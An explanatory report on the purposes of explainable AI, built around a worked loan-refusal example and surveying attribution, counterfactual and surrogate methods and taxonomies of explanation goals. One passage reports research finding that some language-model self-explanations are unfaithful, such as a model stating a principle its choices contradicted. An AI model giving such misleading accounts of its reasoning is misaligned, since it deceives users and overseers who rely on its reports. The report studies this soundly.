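# What explanations of AI systems are for: epistemic, pragmatic, protective, psychological and normative functions

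## One refused loan and five reasons to ask why

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that aims to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers worked on this problem decades ago for expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, links the recent revival of interest to evidence that people are reluctant to use AI systems they do not trust.

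Most of the revived work concerns machine learning. Developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data. The algorithm then sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. A developer can read every parameter and still not know why the model refused one application and accepted another. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as a particular person's lack of knowledge. A bank teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know the right format for a date of birth, while an engineer who maintains the system needs to know which internal variables drive the result. The same system can therefore be clear to the teller and opaque to the engineer.

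Lenders face this problem in practice because the law often requires them to give reasons. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must send a notice listing the "principal reasons" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). India's central bank has a similar rule, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the difficulty it creates. A bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees has no single coefficient to quote. In its letter, the bank could name the feature that mattered most in a simplified copy of the model, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or include an explanation that a loan officer writes afterwards.

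### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a lender scores applications with this formula:

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at current address

The lender approves any application that scores 8 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, and the lender refuses her.

This model is a useful test case because it is transparent, so a reader can check any explanation of the refusal against the formula. Years at an address are also a factor in real lending. The sample refusal notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), include "length of residence" as a reason a lender can give, and the lender need not explain how or why it counted.

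### Four forms of explanation

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, probably the best-known method. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and a baseline, usually the average output. For a formula like the lender's, if the inputs are independent of one another, each attribution is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant, in round figures, earns £40,000, has no missed payments and has spent three years at the same address, and so scores 11.

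| Input | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Single change that reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 | £45,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 | 0 |
| Years at address | 2 | 3 | 1 × (2 − 3) = −1 | 5 |

The attributions sum to −6, the change from 11 to 5. In more complicated models the inputs interact, so an input's effect depends on which others the calculation has already included. SHAP averages that effect over every possible order of adding the inputs.

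The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and the answer varies with the comparison they have in mind. A neighbour with the same income, the same two years at the address and no missed payments scores 8. If that neighbour is the baseline, the missed payment accounts for the whole difference of −3, and income and address account for none of it. These attributions and the ones from the earlier baseline are both correct.

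A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the form to XAI with the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that would have been offered at £45,000. That statement is true of this applicant too, but so are two others. She would have scored 8 with no missed payment, and also with five years at her address. A combination of changes, such as an income of £40,000 and three years at her address, would also have been enough. The model does not determine which of these a lender reports, so a lender who reports only one has made a choice.

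The attributions are an unreliable guide to the counterfactuals. They divide up the six-point gap between her and the average applicant, whereas the decision depended on the three-point gap between her and the threshold. Raising her income to the average, for example, removes the whole −2 but only brings her score to 7, so she is still refused.

A third form is a *simple approximating model*, or surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME, which builds a surrogate for a single prediction, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME generates many altered versions of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple model, typically a short weighted sum, to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the real case. Applied directly to the lender's three numbers, this procedure would recover weights of 2, −3 and 1, because the lender's formula is a weighted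 sum with the same weights for every applicant. There would be little point in doing this, since the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee remark.

The approximation is useful when the original system is nonlinear. Suppose the lender's system stops adding points for years at an address after the tenth. A surrogate fitted around this applicant would give each year a weight of 1, while one fitted around a man with fifteen years at his address would give it 0. Each would be accurate locally, for cases like the one it explains, but not globally, for the whole system. The forms of explanation also overlap, since Lundberg and Lee count LIME's weighted sums as feature attributions.

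Language models have added a fourth form, the *self-explanation*, a model's own written account of why it gave an answer. If the lender used a language model to read applications, it could ask the model for a reason and might get the reply that the missed payment suggests trouble with existing debts. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, attribute the appeal of self-explanations to their accessibility. Anyone can read such a reply, whereas older attribution methods take a lot of computation to run on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

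### Faithful and plausible

The sentence about the missed payment sounds right, but the missed payment may have had nothing to do with the output. XAI researchers distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it seems to its reader, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against conflating the two and suggested that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The lender's bare formula is perfectly faithful, but many applicants would get little from it.

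Self-explanations make the distinction harder to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argued that the way developers train language models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. The best evidence on how much this matters is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed a detail or two and had other models predict the new answer, with and without the original explanation. The explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. An increase from 80% to 84%, for example, would be a fifth of the possible improvement.

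So the explanations carried information about behaviour but left a good deal out. Between 5% and 15% were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and gave its principle as avoiding active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

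Larger models may explain themselves better, though the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input to change their own prediction, and larger models succeeded much more often. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size in one family of open models and tended to improve in another, but they saw no clear trend among proprietary models.

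Measuring faithfulness involves choices even when the whole model is visible. One way to test a refusal notice that mentions only the missed payment is to replace that input with its average value and check whether the refusal disappears. It does, because the score rises to 8. Another test keeps the missed payment, sets everything else to average, and checks whether the refusal remains. It doesn't, because 8 − 3 + 3 is also 8, and the lender would approve. The notice therefore passes one reasonable test of faithfulness and fails another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of measure must depend on the setting in which people will use the explanation.

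### Form, audience and function

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) separates four questions that discussions of XAI often conflate: what someone wants explained, to whom, how, and why. For the refused loan, the "what" could be this one refusal, the formula as a whole, or the lender's practice of using a formula. The "how" is the explanation's form, such as an attribution or a counterfactual. The "why" is its *function*, meaning what it should achieve for someone.

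Audience has had the most attention. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett and colleagues (2018) argued that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom, and they set out the roles people play around a machine learning system. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match explanation methods to roles. For example, they assign the tracing of a model's internal circuits to developers, and counterfactuals to groups that include decision subjects, the people a system makes decisions about.

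This is sensible, but people in the same role can want explanations for different purposes. Dhar and colleagues themselves list three goals for decision subjects: to understand a decision, to contest it, or to build trust in it. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal may need details that a reassuring letter would leave out. The same wording can also serve different purposes. "With five years at your address, you would have been approved" could be advice to wait or the first evidence in a discrimination complaint.

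### Five things the explanation could be for

The developer who inherits the lender's model asks how it works. An explanation that answers her has an *epistemic function*, which means it gives someone knowledge or understanding of a model, or of the world through the model. From the formula she can work out that one missed payment counts for as much as £15,000 of income or three years at an address. The formula can also help her learn about borrowers, such as whether missed payments really predict default, but only if the model has picked up a real pattern in how people repay.

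The applicant may not be interested in the model and may only want to know what to change. Explanations with a *pragmatic function* enable someone to do something, such as fix a model or change a future outcome. The single changes in the table seem to be what she needs, but she can't undo a missed payment and may not be able to earn an extra £15,000 a year. The developer also has pragmatic uses for explanations, such as finding out why the model does badly on a certain kind of applicant.

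The applicant or a regulator might suspect that something has gone wrong. An explanation serves a *protective function* when it helps to prevent, detect or remedy harm, including error and discrimination. Buchholz imagines a woman who believes she was refused a loan because of her low salary, when her application actually contained transposed digits. Similarly, the missed payment here might belong to somebody else, in which case the applicant's true score is 8 and the lender should have approved her. Every explanation computed from the faulty record would still be faithful to the model, but she could at least see from the attributions that the missed payment is the entry most worth checking.

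Discrimination is harder to see. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a credit score by proxy. Zednik gives the example of a system that has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Years at an address could work the same way, because someone who arrived in the country two years ago cannot have lived at an address there for five. With no missed payments, someone with two years at an address needs £30,000 to qualify, while someone with five needs only £15,000. A regulator would have to find out which people tend to have spent less time at their address, and that information isn't in the formula or in any explanation of one refusal.

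Suppose the record is correct and the applicant has no plans to reapply. She may still want to make sense of what happened. An explanation has a *psychological function* when it changes a person's feelings or attitude, such as their satisfaction, their trust, or their ability to come to terms with an event. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues include giving comfort among the roles of explanations in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022). They also cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept empty information if it is phrased as a reason. This function is therefore unusually easy to serve badly, because a letter can satisfy the applicant without telling her anything.

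Finally, a citizen with no loan and no application might ask why years at an address should count at all. An explanation serves a *normative function* when it gives grounds for judging whether a decision, or the use of a system, is justified. An attribution of −1 records how much the address counted, but even a precise figure doesn't show that it should have counted. An answer might appeal to repayment records, to fairness towards people who move often, or to law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski discusses, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. People could reasonably disagree about whether time at an address belongs on that list. Górski concludes that borrowers need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation.

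These five labels are a working grouping, and researchers have no agreed list. Other authors make similar distinctions under different names, and some of their categories span more than one of these five. Wachter and colleagues, for example, say explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Understanding is epistemic and getting a better result is pragmatic, but contesting can be protective or normative. An applicant who shows that the missed payment was never hers is using the explanation to protect herself, while one who accepts every figure but argues that the lender should not have considered her address is asking for a justification.

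## How researchers, lawyers and standards bodies have classified the purposes

Lists of the purposes of explanation predate the current interest in machine learning, and most reflect a problem their authors needed to solve. For example, a list for people who build film recommenders includes persuading the customer, which a list for regulators leaves out. The five functions in this report group the purposes differently from these lists, and the fit is sometimes awkward.

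### Lists for people who build systems

Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt published one of the earlier lists in 2005, with five goals for explanations. They worked on case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new situation by finding a similar one in its memory. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) restate the goals in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*. The user may want to know how the system reached its answer (*transparency*), why the answer is a good one (*justification*), why a question the system asks matters (*relevance*), or what the system's concepts mean (*conceptualisation*). The user may also want to learn about the subject itself, as in a tutoring program (*learning*).

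CREEK, which the group tried out on hospital wards, supports three of the five purposes. It recognises what is happening on a ward by matching the people present, their roles, the time of day and other details to a stored case. For transparency, it draws the links between the current situation and the stored case, such as a person labelled SPL8 who appears in both. For conceptualisation, it lets the user look up SPL8 and find that it stands for a nurse. For justification, it lets the user check why it treated 10:02 and 10:40 as a match. It calculates that the two times are 95% similar, given that times in its records range from 9:50 to 16:10.

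This justification is thin because it explains the match but gives no reason to think that events at similar times of day are of the same kind. Despite the goal's name, CREEK's way of meeting it is closer to the epistemic function than to the normative one.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), Tintarev and Masthoff pointed out that researchers studying these systems, which suggest things to watch or buy, often set out to test one benefit of an explanation but measured another. For instance, the designers of a restaurant adviser counted how often users accepted its first suggestion, which reflects how quickly people decide more than how well they choose.

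Tintarev and Masthoff therefore want evaluators to say in advance which of seven aims they are testing:

- transparency (explaining how the system works)
- scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong)
- trust (increasing users' confidence in the system)
- effectiveness (helping users make good decisions)
- persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy)
- efficiency (helping users decide faster)
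- satisfaction (making the system easier or more enjoyable to use)

An explanation can achieve one of these aims without another. For example, "It is a funny comedy" may be effective because it helps someone choose a film well, but it is not transparent if the system picked the film only because similar customers had liked it. Tintarev (2023) still used the same seven aims in her inaugural lecture.

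Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey of XAI has a shorter list, based on what someone does with an explanation. People use explanations to justify results, control a system and keep it from going wrong, improve it, or discover something new.

### Lists that start from who is asking

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 publications to collect what people hoped XAI would deliver. They extracted 29 "desiderata", including acceptance, accountability, usefulness and verification, and assigned them to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Where a publication didn't say who wanted something, they chose the stakeholder themselves, mostly by common sense.

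Langer and colleagues also proposed a model of how an explanation helps to satisfy a desideratum. A method provides information, which improves someone's understanding, and the better understanding helps them get what they want. Context affects how well the last two steps work.

In this model, a desideratum can be satisfied substantially, meaning that the system has the property someone wants, such as fairness, and epistemically, meaning that the person can tell whether it does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, also adopts this model. A clear explanation of a discriminatory lending system would satisfy an applicant's desideratum of fairness only epistemically, because the applicant could tell that the system was unfair.

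Standards bodies tend to start from stakeholders too. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the five groups in P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An end user might want to ask "why did you do that?", while a certifier needs to know how the developers verified and validated the system. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification, starts from stakeholders' objectives and relates explanation methods to them over a system's life cycle.

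This is a natural choice for a standard, because its drafters can't interview each future reader of an explanation and have to guess what a typical certifier or bystander will need.

### Lists from philosophy and law

In 2018, Selbst and Barocas identified three kinds of reason for the law to require explanations of automated decisions. An explanation can help people act, for instance by showing them how to get a different result. It can expose the basis of a decision so that others can evaluate it. Or it can be good in itself, because respect for a person's autonomy and dignity requires it. A lender that owes an applicant an explanation as a matter of respect would still owe it if she learned nothing useful from it and felt no better. None of the five functions covers this third reason, because each is something an explanation achieves.

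The philosopher Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by what a person would change after receiving one. He uses two distinctions. An explanation can concern the mechanism or its social setting, and it can concern a particular case or the general pattern. Together they give four types:

- *Diagnostic* explanations identify what inside the model produced a particular output, so that someone can alter the model.
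- *Expectation* explanations describe how a model generally behaves, so that someone can choose or design a model with reliable habits.
- *Explication* explanations make an output understandable to a particular person. The thing to change is the presentation.
- *Role* explanations justify using the model for this job at all. Here the remedy might be a human reviewer or a new regulation.

Yao illustrates the difference with a wrong prescription. Confirming that a doctor wrote it answers the question about the role, but somebody still has to find out whether the doctor misjudged the case or a diagnostic tool failed. Yao also thinks some types of explanation depend on others. An explication, for example, should rest on an accurate diagnosis, because otherwise it may be easy to understand but wrong about the model.

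Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) argue in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* that explainability has only instrumental value, so anyone who demands it should say what it is for. They were responding to the assumption that good AI must be explainable AI. They divide purposes by activity into functional purposes for developing AI, social or economic purposes for deploying it, and normative purposes for governing it. *Explanation needs and ethical demands* (2024) adds a fourth category, epistemic purposes, for people who do research with AI.

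Buchholz instead poses four questions about an explanation and lets whoever applies his account specify the goal, so the account can accommodate any of these lists.

### Rules and official guidance

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, began from what governments had actually done. His five uses run from narrow rules to broad ones:

- The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires specific reasons for refusing credit.
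- Guidance from the US Federal Reserve encourages banks to let independent staff challenge their models.
- A Colorado law on unfair discrimination in insurance makes explanation part of how insurers show compliance.
- A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have helped injured people bring claims despite a system's opacity.
- An Idaho law requires openness about the models and data that courts use to assess defendants before trial.

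These are types of policy instrument, and one instrument can have several purposes. For example, legislators, regulators and courts have said that giving reasons for a credit refusal is meant both to educate consumers, so that they can improve their credit or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination.

Some official lists cover the quality or content of explanations rather than their purposes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out four principles: a system should give an explanation, the explanation should be meaningful to its audience, the explanation should be accurate, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. A lender could satisfy all four without deciding what the explanation was for.

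The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked with the Alan Turing Institute to list six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The types are divided by subject, but most of the subjects suggest a use. A responsibility explanation, for example, identifies whom to ask for a human review. The institute wants a rationale explanation to cover both the model's logic and how the result applies to the person's own circumstances.

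### How the lists fit the five functions

In the table, a dash marks a gap and a question mark marks a doubtful fit. The table omits Buchholz, NIST and the two technical standards because none of them provides a list of purposes.

| Scheme | Epistemic | Pragmatic | Protective | Psychological | Normative | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt | transparency, conceptualisation, learning | relevance (?) | — | — | justification (?) | "Justification" can mean only that the answer fits the system's records |
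| Tintarev and Masthoff | transparency | effectiveness, efficiency | scrutability | trust, satisfaction, persuasiveness (?) | — | Persuasion may serve the seller and not the reader |
| Adadi and Berrada | discover | improve | control | — | justify | "Control" includes ordinary debugging |
| Langer and colleagues | science, education | debugability, performance, usability | safety, security, fairness | satisfaction, confidence, acceptance | morality, legal compliance | Many entries are properties of the system, not effects of an explanation |
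| Selbst and Barocas | — | enabling action | — | — | basis for evaluation | Explanation as good in itself fits nowhere |
| Yao | diagnostic, expectation, explication | diagnostic | — | — | role | All four types are meant to support some intervention |
| *Explanation needs and ethical demands* | epistemic ends | functional ends | legal demands (?) | economic ends (?) | ethical, political and legal demands | Satisfying users is both a feeling and a business aim |
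| O'Shaughnessy | — | credit reasons | all five uses | — | challenge to bank models (?) | The division is by policy instrument |
| ICO and Alan Turing Institute | rationale, data | — | responsibility, safety and performance | — | fairness, impact (?) | The division is by subject matter |

The epistemic column is the fullest, partly because "transparency" and "understanding" are broad terms. The psychological column is empty for more than half of the schemes, and its entries come mainly from work on people who use a product or might buy it. Hardly anyone who writes about decision subjects lists peace of mind as a purpose, although an applicant who doesn't plan to reapply might want only that.

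The same word often means different things in different rows. Alpsancar and colleagues use "functional" for the purpose of keeping a system running, which this report classes as pragmatic. "Justification" is more confusing, because Kofod-Petersen and colleagues use it for showing that an answer is good, while Yao uses it for whether anyone should be using the model in a given role. A lender who reads that a method "provides justifications" would need to find out which sense its inventors meant.

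### Is trust a purpose?

Trust is the most cited item in the table by Langer and colleagues. They list 67 publications that claim a link between explanation and trust without testing it, and 11 that tested it. Of those 11, two supported the link, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. The count is from 2021, but it suggests that people put trust on these lists because they hoped explanations would produce it, rather than because they had seen that happen.

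The lists also differ in how they define the aim of trust. Tintarev and Masthoff define it as increasing users' confidence, whereas Langer and colleagues define it as calibrating appropriate trust. The two aims may coincide when the system is good. But if a loan officer is using a model that performs badly on self-employed applicants, an explanation that makes him more confident in it succeeds by the first definition and fails by the second, under which he should trust the model less in those cases.

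Yao treats trust as a result to reach by combining types of explanation, not as a category of its own. He recommends that users who need to calibrate their trust get explications, to understand individual outputs, and expectation explanations, to know how robust the model is. Tintarev and Masthoff similarly note that transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of the inner workings they see.

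Raising confidence and calibrating trust seem best treated as two purposes. Raising confidence is a psychological purpose, and someone can pursue it whatever the quality of the system. Calibrated trust matters mostly because it helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, so it belongs with the pragmatic and protective functions. A developer who writes "trust" in a specification without saying which purpose is meant omits the most important detail.

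### Roles and tasks

A person's role is only a rough guide to why they want an explanation. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant with a serious interest in machine learning who wants to know both why the bank turned her down and how the system works inside. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that one person can belong to several of their classes, and that a novice developer may not want the same things as an expert developer.

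*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) drops the roles and sorts needs into long-term goals, more immediate objectives and specific tasks. In the 58 papers it classifies this way, debugging or improving a model came up in 21, while assessing the reliability of a given prediction came up in only 5. That imbalance is hard to see in a scheme based on roles, which gives "developer" and "user" one row each.

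Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes the more basic objection that matching methods to the usual stakeholders leaves out ethicists, policymakers, political scientists and others who also have to judge AI systems, along with most of what they would ask about. Her example is Nora, a competent job candidate whom an employer rejects on an algorithm's recommendation. Nora could ask about the training data, the learning process, the function that the system learned, the choice of features used to represent her, or the effect of each feature on the result. Kasirzadeh finds that most XAI methods address only the learned function and the effects of features. Attributions over the existing features can't answer someone who thinks the employer measured the wrong things about Nora, because that person needs to know why those features were chosen.

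Roles are still useful because a standards body has to group people somehow, and job titles are easy to check. But if a bank can ask its loan officers what they are trying to do, it will learn more from their answers than from looking up "user" in a table.

### Ends that are also means

Many of the overlaps between categories arise because people want some of these things for the sake of others. The developer of the loan model may want to understand it because she is curious, or because she can't fix it otherwise. Tintarev and Masthoff list transparency alongside effectiveness as if the two were alternatives, but a user might want transparency for the sake of effectiveness.

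Langer and colleagues go further and argue that, in their model, explanations satisfy desiderata in general through understanding. If they are right, the other four functions would all depend on the epistemic one.

The credit law looks like a counterexample. In 1976 the US Senate argued that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices". An officer at one lender similarly said that developers choosing variables have to ask themselves whether they are comfortable telling the public what they rely on. This effect comes before any applicant receives a notice, so it could happen even if few applicants understood the notices, which some analysts quoted by O'Shaughnessy think are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly.

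Langer and colleagues could reply that lenders only worry about the notices because somebody, such as a regulator or a journalist, might understand them. That is plausible and preserves part of their claim, but the effect on lenders still doesn't depend on the applicant's own understanding. An explanation can have a protective function through its effect on the person who has to give it. Most of the lists miss this because they cover only what the recipient gets.

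Few of these authors present their categories as complete or exclusive. Yao says his taxonomy is neither complete nor the only one possible, and Langer and colleagues describe their table of desiderata as a set of examples. Tintarev and Masthoff say their aims can support or contradict each other. The five functions in this report are also not meant to be complete or exclusive, and they too can support or contradict each other.

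### What a stated end rules out

Buchholz makes the most developed argument that purposes should constrain methods. He borrows a principle from means-end epistemology, a branch of philosophy that judges ways of forming beliefs by how well they serve a person's aims. The principle is that someone with a given end ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. An XAI method is therefore suitable when it helps provide the explanation a particular person needs of a particular topic for a particular goal.

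A method is right for an end if and only if it furthers that end. This excludes methods that don't further the end, however popular they are, and prevents anyone from dismissing a method that does. One method may be right for two different ends. Making an end more precise reduces the number of methods that further it. For example, "explain the model" excludes almost nothing, while "tell an applicant without technical training why the lender refused her" excludes a detailed account of the system's internal processes.

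An explanation is often a means to a further goal, such as contesting a decision. In such cases, Buchholz advises starting from that goal, working out what the person would need to know to achieve it, and then looking for a method that could provide that information.

His main example is counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues offered both for contesting a decision and for getting a better one next time. Buchholz, relying on work by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, concludes that they suit contesting but not *recourse*, which is the ability to obtain a better decision by changing one's circumstances. A counterfactual describes a change to the model's inputs, but when a person changes one thing in the world, other things tend to change too.

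The loan formula shows how this could happen. The applicant learns that she would have qualified with an income of £45,000. She finds a job at that salary in another city, moves there and reapplies. She has now spent 0 years at her current address, so her score is 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but it described an applicant with the higher income and the old address.

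A counterfactual works much better for contesting the refusal. If the missed payment isn't hers, she can use the counterfactual to show that correcting the record should reverse the decision, without having to predict the consequences of her own actions.

The argument is persuasive within its limits, but "counterfactuals ought not be used for recourse" is too strong as a general rule. If the applicant could get a raise in her present job, the advice about income would be good. Whether a method furthers an end depends on the facts of the case. Some methods also further an end more than others, but Buchholz's principle doesn't rank them.

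### Choosing among the methods that remain

Buchholz concedes that several suitable methods will usually be left, however precisely someone states the topic and the stakeholder. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) suggests other criteria. Its questionnaire for companies asks what the stakeholder wants to do with the explanation, but it also covers the type of model, its inputs and outputs, whether the individual features make sense to the stakeholder, and whether they prefer text, pictures or rules. It also asks whether the company could use an inherently transparent model instead.

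US credit law is a good test because the purposes of explanation are on record and the rules are unusually detailed. According to O'Shaughnessy, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. These requirements considerably narrow the choice of explanation method.

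However, it doesn't settle the choice. The official notes allow various methods, such as listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For the applicant in the previous section, that method would produce three reasons, while comparing her with the neighbour who only just qualified would produce one, the missed payment. Either notice would be accurate and would tell her something about how to improve her credit.

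A change of purpose can also change how reliable a method has to be. Under SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve guidance that O'Shaughnessy discusses, banks should cultivate "effective challenge" of their models by independent and influential critics, and should use a variety of statistical tests because a single one is rarely sufficient. O'Shaughnessy thinks explanation methods fit well here, since several inconclusive results can together justify or undermine a design decision. A somewhat inaccurate surrogate model could still alert an internal critic to a possible problem, such as the use of years at an address as a proxy for national origin, which the critic would then check against other evidence. An applicant who received the same surrogate's output as the official reasons for her refusal would probably have no way to check it.

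## Explanations for understanding

Most people who ask for an explanation want something beyond understanding, such as a better answer next time. Langer and colleagues' model implies that they have to understand something first, which is the argument for treating the epistemic function as basic. An applicant who can't follow an explanation can't act on it or dispute it, and any reassurance it gives her has no basis.

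Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that justification also depends on understanding. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her low income made default likely. Fleisher holds that this gives her a genuine justification only if income drove the decision and she is in a position to understand the reason. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) cite research suggesting that the main function of explanations between people is to help them learn, although XAI papers seldom mention learning as a goal.

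The dependence is only partial, as the credit law's effect on lenders showed. Understanding also doesn't guarantee any further benefit, since an applicant can know exactly why the lender refused her and still have no way to earn more.

### What it takes to understand a model

If explanations are for understanding, researchers need to know what understanding is before they can tell whether a method works. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that without an account of understanding, XAI lacks a well-defined goal. Philosophers of science traditionally started instead with what makes an explanation good and assumed that understanding would follow from it.

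On the traditional view, a scientific explanation has to be true. Páez doubts that anyone can explain opaque models in this sense. A deep neural network, for example, passes its input through many layers of simple connected units, and he thinks nobody can give a true account of why it produced a particular output. Understanding may not require an entirely true account. It also varies with the person. A physics student can hope to master the best explanations in physics, but nobody expects a parole officer who uses a risk model to have a computer scientist's expertise.

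Páez later proposed a test of understanding in *Axe the X in XAI*, drawing on the philosophers de Regt, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. By this test, someone understands a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what would happen if an input changed, or to fix, improve or even game the system.

The applicant who moved to another city for a £45,000 salary would have failed this test. If she had understood the formula, she could have seen that giving up two years at her address would lose her two points, so she would need a salary of £55,000.

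Other people can test whether the applicant understands by asking her what would happen if she moved, rather than taking her word for it. Páez also uses this test to argue that surrogates of the whole model, such as short decision trees, are better than isolated counterfactuals. A counterfactual shows how to change the output, but not why the output changes.

Fleisher also uses understanding to define the field's vocabulary. A model is transparent, or interpretable, to a person if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable to them if it comes with a method whose output puts them in a position to understand why the model made its decision. Someone may be unable to understand a model because a company keeps it secret, because only experts can follow it, or because even its developers can't, and these definitions cover all three cases.

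The definitions don't specify how much understanding is enough. A loan officer who has to spot bad refusals needs to understand more than one who only has to read them out. If understanding is the ability to use what one knows, then the intended use determines how much is enough, and the epistemic and pragmatic functions depend on each other.

### One output, a whole model and the world

Fleisher repeats an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, whose classifier was good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the snow in the background. Each LIME explanation concerns one output, so a developer who reads the explanation for a single photograph learns that snow mattered there, but has to read more of them to find out whether it usually does.

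Understanding *a whole model* means grasping how its inputs combine across many cases. One of Páez's examples is a decision tree that imitates a model of diabetes risk. A doctor can follow one branch for a patient and then another to see what would change the prediction.

*Learning about the world from a model* is different again. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, point out that biologists have learned a great deal from it about which structures proteins have, but not about why proteins fold into them.

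A scientist can also find out what information a model has learned without knowing how the model works. In particle physics, researchers suspected that a network had learned certain physical quantities on its own. When they statistically removed the information about those quantities from the data, the network's performance fell sharply. They could conclude that the network had been using this information, but not how it stored or processed it.

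### Can a false account give understanding?

A surrogate model is bound to misrepresent the original model somewhere. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that if an explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. This leads to what Fleisher calls the rationalization objection. A method like LIME computes something different from the network it describes and sometimes gives different answers, so critics conclude that it offers a plausible story but little real understanding.

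Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules never interact. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Philosophers call deliberate distortions like these *idealizations*. Those in the bat model remove the effects of chance and limited resources, so biologists can see how sharing pays off in the long run.

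LIME distorts in similar ways. Its weighted sums are simple enough to work out by hand. It sets the influence of minor features to zero, which makes it obvious which features mattered. It also ignores large changes to the input and concentrates on small ones, which Fleisher thinks are more useful to someone deciding what to do.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) also compare XAI to scientific modelling in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, but more critically. They argue that a scientific approximation is useful to people who know where it holds, and that XAI researchers generally avoid testing their approximations or working out their limits.

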